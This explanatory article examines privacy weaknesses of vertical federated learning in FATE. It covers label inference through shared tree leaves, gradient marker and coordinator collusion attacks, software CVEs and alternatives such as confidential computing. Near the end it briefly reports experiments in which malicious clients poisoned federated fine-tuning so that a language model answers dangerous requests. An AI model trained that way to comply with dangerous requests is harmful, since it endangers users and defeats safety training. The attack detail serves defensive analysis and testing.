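Suppose ten shared customers, five of whom defaulted, and the model starts by predicting a risk of 0.5 for all of them. For each customer, the bank calculates a gradient, which is 0.5 for those who repaid and −0.5 for those who defaulted, and a curvature, which is 0.25 for everyone at this point. It encrypts these numbers and sends them to the data company, which groups the customers by returned orders and adds up the encrypted numbers in each group. The bank decrypts only the sums.

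| Returned orders | Repaid | Defaulted | Sum of gradients | Sum of curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Three or more | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | 1.25 |

The bank then calculates how much this question would improve the model:

gain = ½ × [G₁²/(H₁ + 1) + G₂²/(H₂ + 1) − G²/(H + 1)]

G₁ and H₁ are the sums for the first group, G₂ and H₂ are those for the second, and G and H are those for all ten customers. The added 1 is a setting that discourages questions based on very few people. The gain here is 1. A question that put three repayers and two defaulters in one group, and two repayers and three defaulters in the other, would have a gain of only 0.11. The bank picks the question with the highest gain, the data company tells it which customers belong in each group, and they repeat the process within each group.

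The bank therefore learns which people behave alike at the data company. The data company learns which customers end up together in the leaves, the final groups that its questions create. *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the data company can use this to infer who defaulted, even though SecureBoost encrypts the gradients. Some of the researchers worked at WeBank.

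The attack measures how often two customers share a leaf. If they do so in 40 of 50 trees, their similarity is 0.8. The data company sorts customers into clusters by similarity. If it already knows the label of one person in each cluster, for example because that person also failed to pay the data company, it gives everyone in the cluster the same label. The attack works well because training puts people with the same outcome together.

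Ren and colleagues proposed two defences, which FATE added in version 1.11.2. The bank can build the first few trees alone, because the early gradients separate defaulters from repayers most clearly. It can also stop sharing a branch once most of the people in it have the same outcome. With a threshold of 75%, the bank would finish both of the example's branches by itself, since 80% of the people in each have the same outcome. Both defences can make the model less accurate because they use less of the data company's information. Combining encryption with multi-party computation could hide the leaves as well, but Ren and colleagues warn that training can then require far more computing resources.

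### Scoring new applicants

After training, each partner keeps its own part of the model. When someone applies for a loan, the bank has to request the data company's part of the calculation. Only the bank sees the final score, but the data company learns from an ordinary request that this person wants a loan.

The bank may also learn about the applicant's shopping. In the linear model, it can subtract its own 0.4 from a total of 0.5 to get the data company's 0.1. If it also knows that the company's parameter is 0.05, it can work out that the applicant returned two orders. The 2022 survey lists an equation-solving attack on logistic regression at this stage. The bank cannot recover every item in the company's part from a single score if many of them are unknown.

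### Encryption and differential privacy

None of the protections in these steps is differential privacy. In 2020, Weng and colleagues listed homomorphic encryption as FATE's basic protection. *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), which introduces a rival framework, reported that FATE had no differential privacy algorithm and no visible plans to add one, and called this one of FATE's biggest weaknesses. It also notes that secure computation stops an adversary from eavesdropping on the data but does not ensure the privacy of the individuals in it. Even if training is perfectly encrypted, the resulting model can still reveal whether Ms Li's record was used.

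Some Chinese products have used differential privacy. Wei and colleagues report that Sage, a machine learning platform with differential privacy from the AI company Fourth Paradigm, passed a certification for the EU's data protection law in 2020. SecretFlow also includes differential privacy functions, but developers must opt in. A bank that buys a "privacy computing" product should therefore ask whether its model will be trained with noise, and at what epsilon. FATE's two defences against label inference reduce a known leak, but tests against attacks measure their protection, which has no mathematical guarantee.

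### When a partner cheats or is hacked

According to *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019), FATE assumes honest-but-curious participants. Weng and colleagues, several of whom worked at Ant Group, tested what could happen if participants colluded or tampered with the data they exchanged. Ant competes with WeBank in this market, but the researchers stress that their attacks target the underlying protocols, not a particular framework.

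In logistic regression, the danger is that the coordinator colludes with one of the partners. The bank and the coordinator can together decrypt the data company's part of each customer's score and follow changes in that company's parameters. If the parameter for returned orders rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and a customer's part rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the customer must have returned two orders, because 0.06 divided by 0.03 is 2. With more items of data, they need more training rounds. In experiments with FATE, Weng and colleagues stole 100% of the other participant's training data this way. The choice of coordinator is therefore as important as the encryption, especially if one partner's software supplier fills the role.

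SecureBoost has no coordinator that a participant could bribe, but a dishonest bank can hide markers in the encrypted gradients. For example, it could add 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to the gradients for four customers. If the markers in a group add up to 1,010, the group contains the second and fourth customers. The data company cannot see the markers because it cannot decrypt the gradients. By comparing groups, the bank learns how customers rank on each item of the company's data.

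Weng and colleagues recovered this ranking with 100% accuracy while training a single tree. They then used it to train a separate model that was as accurate as one trained on the original data. A bank could do the same and stop paying the data company.

Federated learning avoids a central database, but an outsider who breaks into one partner can use the same methods to get some of the other's data. At the data company, the intruder would find the company's records, the list of shared customers and the groups that help to reveal who defaulted. At the bank, the intruder would find the borrowers' records and the decryption key, and could use markers to extract information from the data company during training.

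### Flaws in the software

Attackers can also exploit ordinary programming errors. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a high-severity flaw (7.5 out of 10) in FATE's code for joint decision trees. The flaw, present in versions 0.1 to 1.4.2, let attackers read sensitive information during training. Stronger gradient encryption would not necessarily have helped, because the mistake was in the tree-handling code.

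A newer flaw affects FATE up to version 2.2.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14621* (2026), an error in the component that passes messages between institutions can expose data to the wrong session. The entry rates the severity as low and the attack as difficult, but somebody had already published an exploit. When the entry appeared in July 2026, FATE's maintainers had not yet accepted a proposed fix.

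Other federated learning software has similar problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) reports that the open-source framework FedML, up to version 0.8.9, handles some incoming messages unsafely, which attackers can exploit remotely. The developer did not respond to the warning. Flaws of this type can sometimes let an attacker run commands on the machine that receives the message. Differential privacy would not prevent this, and an attacker who controlled the training program could switch off the noise.

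### Standards and product tests

In November 2020, China's central bank issued a technical standard that sets security and performance requirements for secure multi-party computation in finance. CAICT has tested privacy computing products, including federated learning platforms. Such tests can check whether a product performs the functions it advertises, encrypts its messages and runs fast enough, but a product that does all three could still reveal labels through the leaves of its decision trees.

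The 2020 framework by Wei and colleagues recommends going further, with data security testing divided into legal compliance checks and simulated attacks, such as data theft, membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. For vertical platforms, testers could add the clustering attack by Ren and colleagues, who measure leakage as the share of labels the attack guesses correctly in a sample with equal numbers from each class. With two classes, random guessing would get about 50% right. Testers would also need to try the marker attack, because a test with honest participants would miss it.

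Attack testing seems to have developed slowly. China Unicom's 2023 white paper, written with help from a testing centre under the industry ministry, said that platforms for testing AI security were still at an early stage. These platforms looked for vulnerabilities and tested how well models withstood attacks, but the white paper listed privacy protection among the features they could add later. It also listed the national AI security standards that TC260 was working on in July 2023. These standards covered computing platforms, the assessment of machine learning algorithms, and genetic, voice, gait and face data, but none was specifically about federated learning. The China Communications Standards Association, the telecoms industry body, had been working since at least 2020 on requirements and assessment methods for data security on AI service platforms.

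### Fine-tuning language models

WeBank's developers have also adapted FATE to language models. *FATE-LLM* (2023) describes three versions released by June 2023, which added support for BERT, GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA in turn. The partners usually hold the same kind of data, such as customer conversations, so this is again horizontal federated learning.

The size of the updates is a practical problem. ChatGLM-6B has about six billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter, each client would have to send 12 gigabytes each round for a full update. If a company trains only four million additional parameters with a method such as LoRA, its update is 8 megabytes. FATE-LLM therefore includes methods that reduce communication. It also uses FedIPR, which embeds watermarks so that participants can prove they own the model.

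A watermark doesn't stop a participant from teaching the model to answer dangerous requests, as malicious clients did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues. FATE-LLM also depends on the rest of FATE. According to the 2023 paper, it communicates between institutions using OSX, the component with the flaw reported in July 2026. A company that only wants to fine-tune a chatbot must keep that software up to date as well.

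### The move to confidential computing

The weaknesses of vertical federated learning gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. Weng and colleagues argued in 2020 that many protocols sacrificed data security and user privacy for speed. They are still slow because, as Ren and colleagues note, homomorphic encryption takes up most of the training time in SecureBoost. Each type of model also needs its own protocol, and each protocol can leak information in a different way.

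With confidential computing, the bank and the data company would instead send encrypted records to a trusted execution environment, which decrypts them, matches the customers and trains an ordinary model. The data company would not have to see the groups in the trees, and the bank would not have to receive sums in which it could hide markers. Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu already offered products based on trusted hardware in 2020, according to Wei and colleagues. Ant has since promoted a design that splits the data into secret shares and processes them in trusted environments on several machines, and it set up a separate company for this business in 2024. Ant claims the design is faster than pure cryptography and safer than hardware alone.

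However, the records now leave their holders. If the bank hosts the machines, it has the physical access needed for the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD servers. With an independent host, neither partner would have that access, but both would have to trust the host and the chip manufacturer. Splitting the data between machines helps only if an attacker cannot compromise enough of them.

Government policy allows both approaches. In November 2024, China's National Data Administration published a plan to create more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028, where organisations share data under common rules about who may use it and for what purpose. A bank and a data company that join one must still decide where to process the records, who holds the keys and whether to add noise to the finished model.
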